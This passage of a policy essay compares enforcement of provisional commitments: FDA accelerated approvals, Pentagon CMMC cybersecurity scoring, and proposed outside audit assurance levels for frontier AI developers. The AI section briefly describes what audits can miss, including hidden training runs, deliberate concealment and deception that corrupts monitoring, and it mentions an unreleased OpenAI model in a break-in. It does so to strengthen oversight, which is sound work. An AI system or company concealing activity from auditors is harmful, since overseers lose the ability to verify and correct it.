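By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials in May 2022. These counts come from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Of the 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of those 35 had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late.

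The one-third figure is a share of only the approvals with unfinished trials. The 35 approvals with overdue trials were 13% of all 278, but the other 69 with unfinished trials had not yet reached their dates, and the count leaves out trials that finished late. A later study by Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome gives a better idea of how often companies miss their dates. It examined drugs approved on surrogate measures from 2012 to 2021 and found that half of the confirmatory studies were late, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

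The newest figures cover a wider group of studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reported that hundreds of studies the FDA had ordered after approval were behind schedule. One was a safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that got an ordinary approval in 2021. Hilzenrath found that its maker had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025. If that took four years, enrolling the rest at the same pace would take more than fifty. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA has identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused.

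Companies can make a lot of money while a trial is late. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late approvals. That is about $250 million per drug per year. A company that expects its drug to pass gains little from a delay, but one that expects it to fail gains an extra year of sales for each year the trial is late. At $250 million a year and an even chance of failure, one year's delay is worth $125 million in expected sales. Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive.

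### Makena's twelve years on the market

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection, in February 2011 for women who had previously given birth prematurely and were pregnant with one baby. In the first trial, women who took it had fewer births before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to measure whether their babies were healthier or more likely to survive, and it did not show that they were. The FDA therefore required a second trial. The table is based mainly on *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), by the official who ran the hearing on Makena's withdrawal.

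| Stage | What the maker could point to | Evidence that babies benefited |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011: approval | A randomised trial with fewer premature births, and a promise of another | None yet |
| 2011 to 2019: second trial | A well-designed trial with nearly four times as many women | None yet |
| 2019: results | It had completed the trial it promised | No significant effect on babies' health or on births before 35 weeks |
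| October 2020: FDA staff propose withdrawal | A request for a hearing, filed on time, followed by data in December | Nothing new |
| October 2022: hearing | Reasons why the second trial might have failed, and new analyses of its data | Advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit |
| April 2023: withdrawal | Makena was the only approved treatment for the condition | Still none |

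Up to 2019, this record looks like good faith. The maker ran a large trial that could fail, and such a trial is hard to fake. An observer who tracked only whether the company was doing the promised work would have found no fault with it.

The items from 2020 onwards are much weaker evidence, because a company could produce them whether or not the drug worked. Covis, which bought Makena's maker after the hearing request, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. This was reasonable to investigate, and FDA staff agreed that the two groups of women differed. But when they checked, they found no evidence that those differences changed the drug's effect.

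Covis also applied a new outcome measure to 294 women who had joined the trial early in pregnancy. It reported that Makena worked better in women whose last baby had come especially early. When FDA staff ran the same analysis on a similar group from the first trial, they did not find the pattern. Anyone who divides a failed trial into enough groups will find one in which the drug seems to help, so such a finding counts for little unless the company predicted it. The advisers voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective.

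The withdrawal took 30 months from the first proposal, and Covis was not responsible for most of that time. The company's extra time to file its data added about one month. The FDA then took more than eight months to grant a hearing and another 14 to hold it, partly because of disputes over documents. The ordinary procedure was slow enough that a company wanting to keep selling hardly needed to obstruct it.

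### What the finished trials showed for cancer drugs

Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs end in full approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 granted from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. Two other studies looked at shorter periods: one by Liu and colleagues, described in the ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years*, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

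| Study | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Evidence of help to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% | Longer survival in 33% of those converted |
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | Longer survival or better quality of life in 43% |
| *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | Longer survival in 30%, unknown in 37% |

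The studies share many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, all three show that full approval does not mean a drug has been proved to help people live longer. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 29 of the 46 became full approvals, but only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life. According to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), they also examined 48 conversions, of which 29, or 60%, relied on surrogate measures again. A company can therefore keep its promise to run another trial without settling the question the first one left open.

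Some of the drugs without a proven survival benefit may still work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which hides part of its effect on survival. Preventing them from switching would often be unethical. But the regulator can ask the company to choose, before the trial begins and anyone knows the result, a measure of benefit that stays valid when patients switch.

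Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that lengthened survival tended to reach full approval sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 years for the rest. They concluded that delay should be a warning sign for patients and doctors. Delay is a less reliable sign of a company's effort. A large effect can be shown in a smaller, shorter trial, so a diligent company with a mediocre drug may also be slow.

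### What Congress changed in 2022

Some companies had not enrolled a single patient, or even settled the design of the trial, more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers:

- It must set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
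- It may require the trial to be under way before approval.
- Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report.
- A new withdrawal procedure gives the company a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner, and the FDA can use it when a company misses its conditions through lack of diligence.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), defines "under way" strictly enough that a company can't meet the definition just by enrolling one patient. Enrolment must have started, the completion date must be consistent with diligent work, and progress so far must give enough assurance that the company will meet that date. The company proposes benchmarks, such as the number of hospitals taking part and the rate at which patients join, and the FDA expects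 it to provide the resources to reach them. If the company misses a benchmark, the FDA considers the reason and the plan for catching up before deciding whether to approve the drug. If recruitment is likely to collapse after approval, the agency may require full enrolment before approving the drug.

The railway regulator had to accept whatever yearly milestones the railways chose, but the FDA can reject weak milestones because the company is still waiting for approval.

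Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up full approval. Among the cancer drugs that reached full approval, the median time to get there was 2.8 years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. But Tibau and colleagues compared one factor at a time, and companies that start early may also have better drugs or more money.

Withdrawals have become faster and more common. Makena's case began before the law and stayed under the old procedure, but the FDA removed the blood cancer drug Pepaxto seven months after first proposing it, over the maker's objections. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawn cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. The law does not explain all of the increase, which began before it passed, and most companies gave up their approvals voluntarily at the FDA's request.

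It is too early to tell whether fewer trials are late. Confirmatory trials of successful cancer drugs typically take about three years, so trials of the first drugs approved under the new law are only now coming due. The published progress reports should eventually show whether fewer are late, although Kaltenboeck and colleagues complain that the information is scattered across several websites and not always up to date.

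The reform also does little about approvals that were doubtful from the start. HHS OIG's *How FDA used its accelerated approval pathway raised concerns* identified problems with three of 24 approvals, all granted despite objections from the FDA's own reviewers or advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third has a delayed trial. Many cancer drugs are approved without any promise of a confirmatory trial. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals over the past two decades were ordinary ones for additional uses, based on surrogate measures.

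### Why a provisional approval is hard to take back

Once a drug is approved, the company earns money from sales while the confirmatory trial is delayed, whereas delay before approval cost it money. The burden of proof also shifts from the company, which had to prove that the drug works, to the regulator, which has to build a case for withdrawal. By then, patients have come to rely on the drug, including some who are sure that it helps them.

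Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, shows how difficult this can become. In the confirmatory trial, treated patients improved by only 0.65 points more than untreated ones on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA still fully approved it for patients who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures, and provisionally approved it for those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that the maker, Sarepta, stop shipments. Families protested, and the FDA let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

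Compare Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug that the FDA approved provisionally in June 2020. On 12 June 2026 its maker, Jazz, announced that patients in the confirmatory trial had lived a median of 8.7 months on the drug and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The approval was gone by 30 September, 110 days later, according to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Jazz did what a sincere company should do after a failed trial, but it was also in an easier position than Covis. Zepzelca kept a separate approval for another stage of the disease, whereas Makena lost its only one. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. (In 2011 it had overruled the maker of Avastin, but that drug lost only its use in breast cancer.)

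An AI company that releases a model and promises an outside review later creates a similar problem. Within months, other businesses will have built products on the model, and acting on a bad review will be expensive. A regulator would do better to require that the review be under way before release and that the company state in advance which results would make it withdraw the model. The regulator could also make permission to release the model expire automatically unless the review arrives, so that the company would no longer benefit from delay.

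### Too few patients or too little effort

Companies often say trials are late because patients are scarce or unwilling to take part, and sometimes this is true. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that damages the heart. The small company that developed the drug Forzinity to treat it planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolment in early 2026. If the FDA had required the trial to be running before approval, patients might have had no drug.

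Patients' unwillingness to enroll is also a real obstacle, since few will accept a chance of getting a placebo if their doctor can simply prescribe the drug. But the approval itself creates this obstacle, so a company can foresee it and recruit beforehand. The company can also find out beforehand how many people have the disease. The FDA's 2024 draft advises against accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible, so a company that accepts such an approval has in effect agreed that it can find the patients. A shortage of patients is a good excuse only if something has changed since the approval, such as the arrival of a better treatment.

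An investigator could separate the two explanations by looking at records that the company should already have.

| What to check | If patients are scarce or unwilling | If effort is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals taking part | Many opened on time, but each recruits few patients | Few opened, or they opened late |
| Eligible patients | Staff asked many, and most refused | Staff asked few |
| Other trials in the same disease | Also slow | Recruiting normally |
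| Response to slow recruitment | The company adds countries or changes the design | The company asks for a later date |
| Budget and staff | Similar to the trial that won approval | Much smaller |

The budget may be the most revealing evidence of good faith. Friends of Cancer Research's *FDA panel to consider strategies for timely completion* reports that Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, defined due diligence by the resources a company commits. American prosecutors judge compliance programmes in much the same way.

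Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, fails several of these checks. The FDA approved it in 2009, and the confirmatory trial is due to finish in 2030. Recruitment became harder as doctors adopted the drug, mainly because no trial was running when it was approved. The company also failed to work out what dose to test in combination with other drugs, which had nothing to do with a shortage of patients. The drug changed owners in 2019. A new owner may sincerely need time to take over a trial, but it accepted the obligation when it bought the drug, and a regulator that extends the deadline each time a drug changes owners lets companies delay indefinitely.

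Makena's maker recruited energetically and found most of its patients abroad. Covis later cited their location as a reason to doubt the result. A regulator that accepts a design change to speed up a trial should therefore get the company to agree, before the data arrive, that the result will count.

When an outside review is late, an AI company may similarly say that no qualified reviewer was available. This could well be true, since few organisations can do the work. A regulator could ask how many reviewers the company approached, when it first wrote to them, and what access and payment it offered. The excuse is believable if the company contacted six organisations in January and raised its offer in March, but not if it sent a single email the week before the deadline.

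## Defence contractors' cybersecurity: partial compliance with a floor and an expiry date

A contractor that meets nearly all of the US Defense Department's cybersecurity requirements can win work for 180 days. If it has not closed the remaining gaps by then, its status lapses automatically. By contrast, the drug Makena stayed on sale for another 30 months after FDA staff proposed withdrawing it, while the agency went through its procedure.

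These rules are part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and define how much partial compliance is enough, which gaps cannot be deferred and when the extra time ends. But the department suspended compulsory outside assessments four months before they were due to begin, so most contractors still assess their own compliance.

### From open-ended plans to scores

Defence contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. For years contractors assessed their own compliance and listed any requirements they hadn't met in a "plan of action and milestones". TechVera, an IT company that advises contractors, describes the old rules on these plans as permissive. A contractor could leave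 a plan open indefinitely, so having one was almost no evidence that it would finish the work.

The department set out a five-level certification scheme in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020). The third level included all 110 requirements. Companies objected to the cost and complexity, and the department later cut the scheme to three levels. Meanwhile, contractors reported their own scores to a government database. Today's second level uses the same 110-point scale, according to *CMMC Level 2*, a guide by the law firm McDermott.

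Some of the reported scores were badly wrong. LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors scored the company at −170 in 2024.

An overstated score does not by itself prove dishonesty. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigour "despite our best efforts". It explains that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessments, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself. A sincere contractor might therefore overrate itself by a few points, but would be very unlikely to do so by 280.

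### How the score works

Level 2 covers contractors that handle the sensitive information described above. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. The table gives the number of requirements in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the official text of the scoring rule, and shows which ones a contractor may defer.

| Requirement | Points lost if missing | Number | Can it wait? |
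|---|---|---|---|
| A gap could lead to serious intrusion or theft of information | 5 | 42 | No |
| A gap has a specific and confined effect | 3 | 14 | No |
| Multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) | 5, or 3 if only remote and privileged users have it | 1 | No |
| Encryption | 5, or 3 if it is in use but lacks government validation | 1 | Only in the 3-point case |
| A gap has a limited or indirect effect | 1 | 51 | Yes, for 46 of them |
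| Written security plan | None, but nobody can complete an assessment without it | 1 | No |

The deductions add up to 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203. LOGZONE scored −170, so it had lost 280 of those points. Even if each requirement it met was worth only one point, it met at most 34 of the 110.

### Which gaps can wait

A contractor that falls short can get conditional status if it passes three tests in the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. It must score at least 88 out of 110 points (80%). It may not defer any item worth more than one point, except encryption that works but lacks validation. It also may not defer the security plan or five specific one-point items. Four hypothetical firms show how these tests interact.

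| Firm | What is missing | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three five-point items and seven one-point items | 110 − 15 − 7 = 88 | No, because five-point items cannot wait |
| B | 22 deferrable one-point items | 110 − 22 = 88 | Yes |
| C | Validation of its encryption and 19 deferrable one-point items | 110 − 3 − 19 = 88 | Yes |
| D | Only its log of who enters the premises | 110 − 1 = 109 | No, because this item is on the list of exceptions |

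Firm D's seemingly perverse result comes from a rule that keeps Level 2 from being laxer than Level 1, the basic standard for less sensitive work. The five one-point exceptions cover outside connections, information posted publicly, visitors, entry logs, and keys and other means of entry. All five are also Level 1 requirements, and contractors may not defer anything at Level 1.

Firms A and B have the same score, but A has three gaps that an intruder could exploit. An average can't show that difference, and the scorecards that outsiders publish on AI companies have the same weakness. The ban on deferring serious items stops a contractor from skipping them and making up the points with easy ones, and the 88-point floor stops it from accumulating too many small gaps.

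Conditional status lasts at most 180 days under the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025). During that time the contractor can win the same contracts as one with full status, according to the compliance guide *CMMC Level 2 POA&M*. If an outside firm did the assessment, it must also confirm that the contractor has closed the gaps. If the contractor misses the deadline, its status lapses and it needs a new assessment. A lenient official would therefore have to act to help a late contractor, whereas an FDA official had to act to stop a late company. A regulator copying this scheme should bar companies from deferring the same gap again after a new assessment.

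Under the scoring rule, an assessor counts a requirement as met despite a temporary deficiency if the contractor has reviewed the problem and can show progress in fixing it. A requirement also counts as met if it does not apply, or if the contractor describes a lasting exception in its security plan. Some flexibility is sensible because equipment breaks and old machines cannot always run new software. But a contractor could call an ordinary gap temporary to avoid both the deduction and the 180-day limit. An outside assessor can reject that label, but in a self-assessment the contractor decides whether it applies.

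### A signature and the threat of a lawsuit

Full status lasts three years, and a senior official must affirm every year that the contractor still complies. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a business support centre in North Carolina, points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government. If it is false, the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an official cannot safely sign without checking that the contractor complies.

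The signature gives one named person a reason to ask for evidence that the company might not otherwise collect. It does not show that the person understood the evidence, because an honest official who relies on an overconfident IT department will also sign.

The government has recently settled several cases over contractors' cybersecurity.

| Contractor | Payment | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | June 2026 |
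| Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | September 2026 |
| ILC Dover | $13 million | November 2026 |
| Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries | $5 million | November 2026 |

The figures come from the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* and *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026), and Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*. The settlements resolved allegations and are not findings of guilt. ILC Dover's parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling, and it admitted no liability.

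The LOGZONE and Johnson Controls cases concern conduct before CMMC entered contracts in November 2025. LOGZONE therefore already faced the threat of a lawsuit when it reported its perfect score, and more than two years passed before anyone checked. Suppose the government catches one in ten dishonest contractors (an invented figure). A payment the size of LOGZONE's would then cost such a contractor about $51,000 on average, which could well be less than it saved by skipping the security work. Liability deters lying only if checks are fairly common or penalties are much larger than this.

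### The phase that did not begin

The department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025, starting with self-assessments. A second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors handling sensitive information to pass an outside assessment to win work. The department suspended that phase on 13 July, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, and set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. On 3 September the department ordered contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from contracts, as Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

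The 110 requirements still apply. Contractors must keep assessing themselves and signing affirmations, and the government still checks a selected few. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* notes that officials may still ask for a Level 2 self-assessment. The scoring rule therefore still has a use, but contractors usually score themselves, and they have the most to gain from a high score. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessed scores reached a record high in August 2026 even as contractors doubted their accuracy. Rising scores are weak evidence of better security if the contractors reporting them doubt that they are accurate.

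The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 contractors with an outside Level 2 certification by August 2026, about 2% of the more than 100,000 companies that the department said would need one. Paying for an assessment before it was required is fairly good evidence of effort, although many of these contractors were probably just preparing for November.

Certification after the suspension is better evidence of good faith, because contractors are no longer seeking it to meet the deadline. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes an industry survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Contractors that answer an assessment firm's questions are probably keener on certification than most.

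### Too costly, too few assessors, too much paper

The department's main reason for the suspension was the cost to small firms. The federal Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, or about $70,000 a year for each of 100,000 firms. GAO had also warned in March that some small businesses might leave the defence market.

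These costs matter, but certification accounts for only part of them. CMMC required contractors to prove that they met the security requirements they had already accepted, and added no new ones, so a firm facing a very large bill may not have been meeting them. The Cyber AB adds that about 80% of its assessment firms are small businesses and have largely managed to meet the same standard. This comparison is less persuasive, because a cybersecurity company should find the work much easier than a machine shop would.

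The shortage of assessors is a stronger objection. Davies counted only about 100 approved assessment firms and said that was too few. The Cyber AB lists more than 110 firms with over 1,100 certified individuals. To certify 100,000 contractors over three years, these firms would have to work roughly 25 times as fast as they have since early 2025. The Cyber AB expects capacity to be sufficient by the end of 2028, but experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) say the programme needs thousands of assessors. If the department had kept to its date, it would have shut out contractors that were ready but could not get an appointment, along with those that had done nothing.

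The department could have treated the two groups differently, for example by giving more time only to contractors that had booked an assessment and scored themselves at least 88. The railway regulator's extensions worked somewhat like this. The department instead suspended the requirement for everyone, which rewarded contractors that had waited. Davies insisted that those who had acted early had not wasted their money, but a competitor that spent nothing can now bid for the same contracts. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

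Davies also doubts that the checklist measures the right thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. An assessment describes one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. CMMC also does not address production-line machinery.

The weights seem sensible. The Cyber AB names multi-factor login, access control, activity logs and prompt repair of software flaws as the measures that reduce risk most, and the rule assigns five points to the central requirements in each of these areas. But the Cyber AB also complains that, to pass its own assessment, it had to use particular wording in documents and carry out some exercises solely to satisfy assessors. This complaint about paper compliance is credible because it comes from the body that accredits the assessors. A comparison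 of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors would be much better evidence of whether certification works.

### What AI regulators lack

A regulator could not simply apply an 80% floor to AI companies' safety commitments, because there is no agreed list of requirements. Each company largely writes its own, so it could raise its score by making easier promises. A company that has kept seven of its ten promises scores 70%. If it adds ten easy promises and keeps them all, its score rises to 85% without it fixing any of the three it broke.

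SaferAI's criteria are a possible starting point, but an 80% floor would fail every company, even one that combined all its peers' best provisions. The criteria would also be hard to weight, because AI researchers have little evidence about which missing safeguard is most likely to lead to a catastrophe, comparable to what security experts have learned from long experience of break-ins about which weaknesses attackers use.

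A regulator could start with a short list of requirements that cannot wait, even without agreement on the rest. Protecting model weights against theft is a good candidate, because much of the work is ordinary computer security. The regulator could also require a company to set measurable thresholds and complete its dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model. It could then allow 180 days for less urgent items, such as fuller documentation.

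xAI's framework shows why an expiry date would not be enough without such a list. The company published its draft on 10 February 2025 and the finished version 191 days later, so a 180-day conditional status would have lapsed on 9 August. But xAI released Grok 4 in July, while that status would still have been valid. A rule against deferring thresholds would have applied from the start, because the draft left most of them blank.

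AI safety commitments would also need a substitute for the threat of a false-claims suit, because the False Claims Act protects government money and most of these commitments are not conditions of a government payment. California's ban on misleading statements about frameworks is one substitute, though its penalties are small for the companies it covers. A regulator could add a yearly affirmation by a named executive who has authority to delay a release. If enough people are qualified to do them, regular outside checks would be more feasible than in defence, because the regulator would have perhaps a dozen leading developers to assess instead of 100,000 contractors.

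## Outside auditors and proposed levels of assurance for AI companies

The public would learn little from yearly outside audits of every leading AI developer if the auditors saw only what the companies chose to show them or depended on those companies for their next contracts.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits. It launched on 15 January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an auditor. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank. In an April episode of the *Scaling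 Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole organisations instead of single models.

AVERI's fullest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the month AVERI launched. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and would gain influence if audits became compulsory. The co-authors nevertheless openly acknowledge how little the cheaper audits can establish.

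### Four levels of assurance

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor may see and for how long. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models; abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
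| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
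| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look mostly for mistakes, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also look for lies. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that the model under audit is the one customers use.

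Brundage and colleagues express confidence in words, not probabilities. A favourable AAL-1 audit means the auditor found "no glaring issues", while an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". A very suspicious reader still could not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are extreme. AAL-4 is intended for such cases, including a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

A clean AAL-1 report is much better evidence that a company is careful than that it is honest, because a company willing to deceive could also pass.

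An accurate audit can also mislead if readers treat a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products could have given those products a clean report without ever seeing that model. This is a strong reason for auditors to examine a company's computing records and internal use of AI as well as its products.

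Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

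METR's newer arrangement at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's staff have nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But METR published its first findings three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months.

The level of assurance a company accepts is also evidence of good faith. A company with something to hide risks little by letting an auditor send questions to its model for three weeks, but much more by letting the auditor interview staff and repeat the company's tests. A company that volunteers for an AAL-2 audit should therefore get some credit before the auditor reports anything.

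### What New York and Illinois require

According to AEI, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, the first such rule in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states may have coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits.

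An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required regular audits, as the American Enterprise Institute noted while the bill was in committee. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead requires large developers to register with the state, publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public will not be able to obtain those reports through the state's records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

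New York may yet do more checking than Illinois. Shanklin (2026) reported in *New York will independently test AI models* that a state research centre will test AI models itself. Two legislators have also proposed a second RAISE Act, under which state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have released nothing, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

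Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a competent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

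The auditor's report must state whether the company complied, explain any material deviation, describe the evidence reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". American prosecutors consider nearly the same point when they evaluate compliance programmes, and outsiders cannot assess it from a published framework.

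However, the Act does not specify how deep the audit must go. A company could presumably comply with an audit lasting a few weeks, at roughly AAL-1, unless professional standards came to require more. The penalties would not discourage this, since the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than an AAL-2 audit would have cost.

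State officials may not see the full results either. The company must publish the report within 30 days, but it may redact trade secrets and security details. The Act gives officials access to the report "with redactions", although a later clause implies that they might hold an unredacted copy. If companies redact heavily, Illinois officials will have to take much of the evidence on trust, as readers of METR's reviews do.

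A federal law could replace these rules before anyone completes an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the three states' approaches into federal law, including Illinois's then-pending bill, and barring separate state rules. Federal law might still require audits, as a draft bill from one Republican and one Democrat does, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

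No state requires a company to commission an audit until 2028, so a developer that commissions one in 2027 and publishes the result will provide better evidence of good faith than one that does the same a year later.

### When the polluter hires the auditor

Other industries have tried both unaudited promises and outside audits. In the late 1980s, American chemical manufacturers promised to improve their environmental and safety practices under a programme called Responsible Care, which did not require outside certification for more than a decade. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were not reducing pollution faster than other chemical companies and may have been reducing it more slowly. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants had increased their toxicity-weighted pollution relative to similar plants owned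 by non-members.

Both studies are good evidence that a public promise can coexist with worse conduct. But they cover the years before the industry required outside certification, so they cannot show that certification would have helped. Even a comparison with later years would be hard to interpret, because technology, regulation and the membership changed too.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly outside audits since 1996. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

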